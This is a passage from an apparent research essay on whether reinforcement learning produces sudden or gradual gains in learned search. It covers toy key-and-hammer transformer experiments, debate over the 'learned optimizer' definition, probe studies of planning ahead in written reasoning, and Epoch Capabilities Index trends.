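The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million games by an artificial player that switched with exactly these probabilities. The transformers copied its gradual switching, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning made the switch sharper, and they then chose the hammer only 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two.

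The researchers next made timely switches rarer in the training games. Of 210 reinforcement learning runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some but not all. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch even rarer in these runs because it kept rewarding the key.

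The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted which runs would succeed. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. This explains why many attempts at a few problems work badly. If one chest in 20 is changed, 400 problems include about 20 that the hammer can solve, so one pass through them can produce at most about 20 groups with a win. With 256 attempts at each of 400 problems, only one of ten runs learned to switch. When the runs went through the same problems eight times, all ten did.

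With four to eight times the original amount of training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none had learned before. A behaviour that a model seems unable to learn may therefore only need more training, and two runs with the same settings can differ sharply in whether they learn it. But the switch was already present in the transformers' training games. The abrupt change was in how widely they used it, which is closer to Ruthenis's capability jump than to his mechanistic jump.

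### A loop from outside the weights

Engineers wrote the loop that runs a language model once for each new token, so gradient descent didn't have to build it. But the model still has to learn to propose an approach, detect when that approach has failed and select what to try next, because the loop doesn't generate or compare candidates as AlphaGo's tree search does.

Whether such a model is a learned optimizer depends on whether the text it generates counts as part of the system. The problem may include the objective, and the text may contain several candidates and the model's evaluation of each, so a system that includes the text can satisfy the 2019 definition. The weights alone might not, because every forward pass could apply a heuristic such as "if the last check failed, begin another approach".

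All of this is compatible with the view that networks remain collections of heuristics. But the argument that search wastes a fixed budget of computation is weaker when a model can get more computation by writing more text. In Sokoban, researchers gave the network extra time before its first move, while a reasoning model also learns how long to keep writing.

Written search fits the gradual view well because even half-formed versions of it are useful. A model that notices one mistake in ten does slightly better than one that notices none. Base models also learn from text in which people try something, find an error and correct it, so they can begin reinforcement learning with much of the skill in place. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, this means imitation has already done much of the fixed amount of learning that search requires. However, the all-or-nothing runs with the key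 and hammer show that the use of written search can still spread suddenly if the skill starts out rare enough.

A single written procedure can accept almost any problem that someone can state in words, as Wentworth's general-purpose search would, and this is a difficulty for Ruthenis. Ruthenis can reply that the steps still come from stored modules, and that selecting better among modules isn't the same as being able to create new ones. Sun's model is some evidence against this reply because it mastered puzzles in an unfamiliar language. But its weights changed while it learned, and Ruthenis accepts that gradient descent can create modules.

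A model might also plan its reasoning internally before writing it down. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens in a model's written reasoning. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. This usually did not hold further ahead, except in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. A plan could exist in a form these probes can't detect, but the result is consistent with Xu's finding that models can manage far more steps in writing than in a single pass.

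### Trends across models

If reinforcement learning had carried models across a threshold in general ability, their test scores might have jumped. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In Epoch's figures from September 2026, the best score rose 14 points a year from September 2024. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year.

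The index's trend became steeper and has stayed close to a straight line since. Reasoning models are an obvious possible cause, but the estimated change came some months before OpenAI released its first, o1, and developers were also changing their data and the amount of computation they used. The index is some evidence against a large jump in overall ability among the models released so far. It is much weaker evidence about any one skill, because a sudden gain on a few tests barely changes a score that combines many.

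A trend across models is also weak evidence about the mechanism inside one training run. Each model contributes a single score, usually measured after training has ended, so the index would not show a sudden rise like the one in Sun's experiment.
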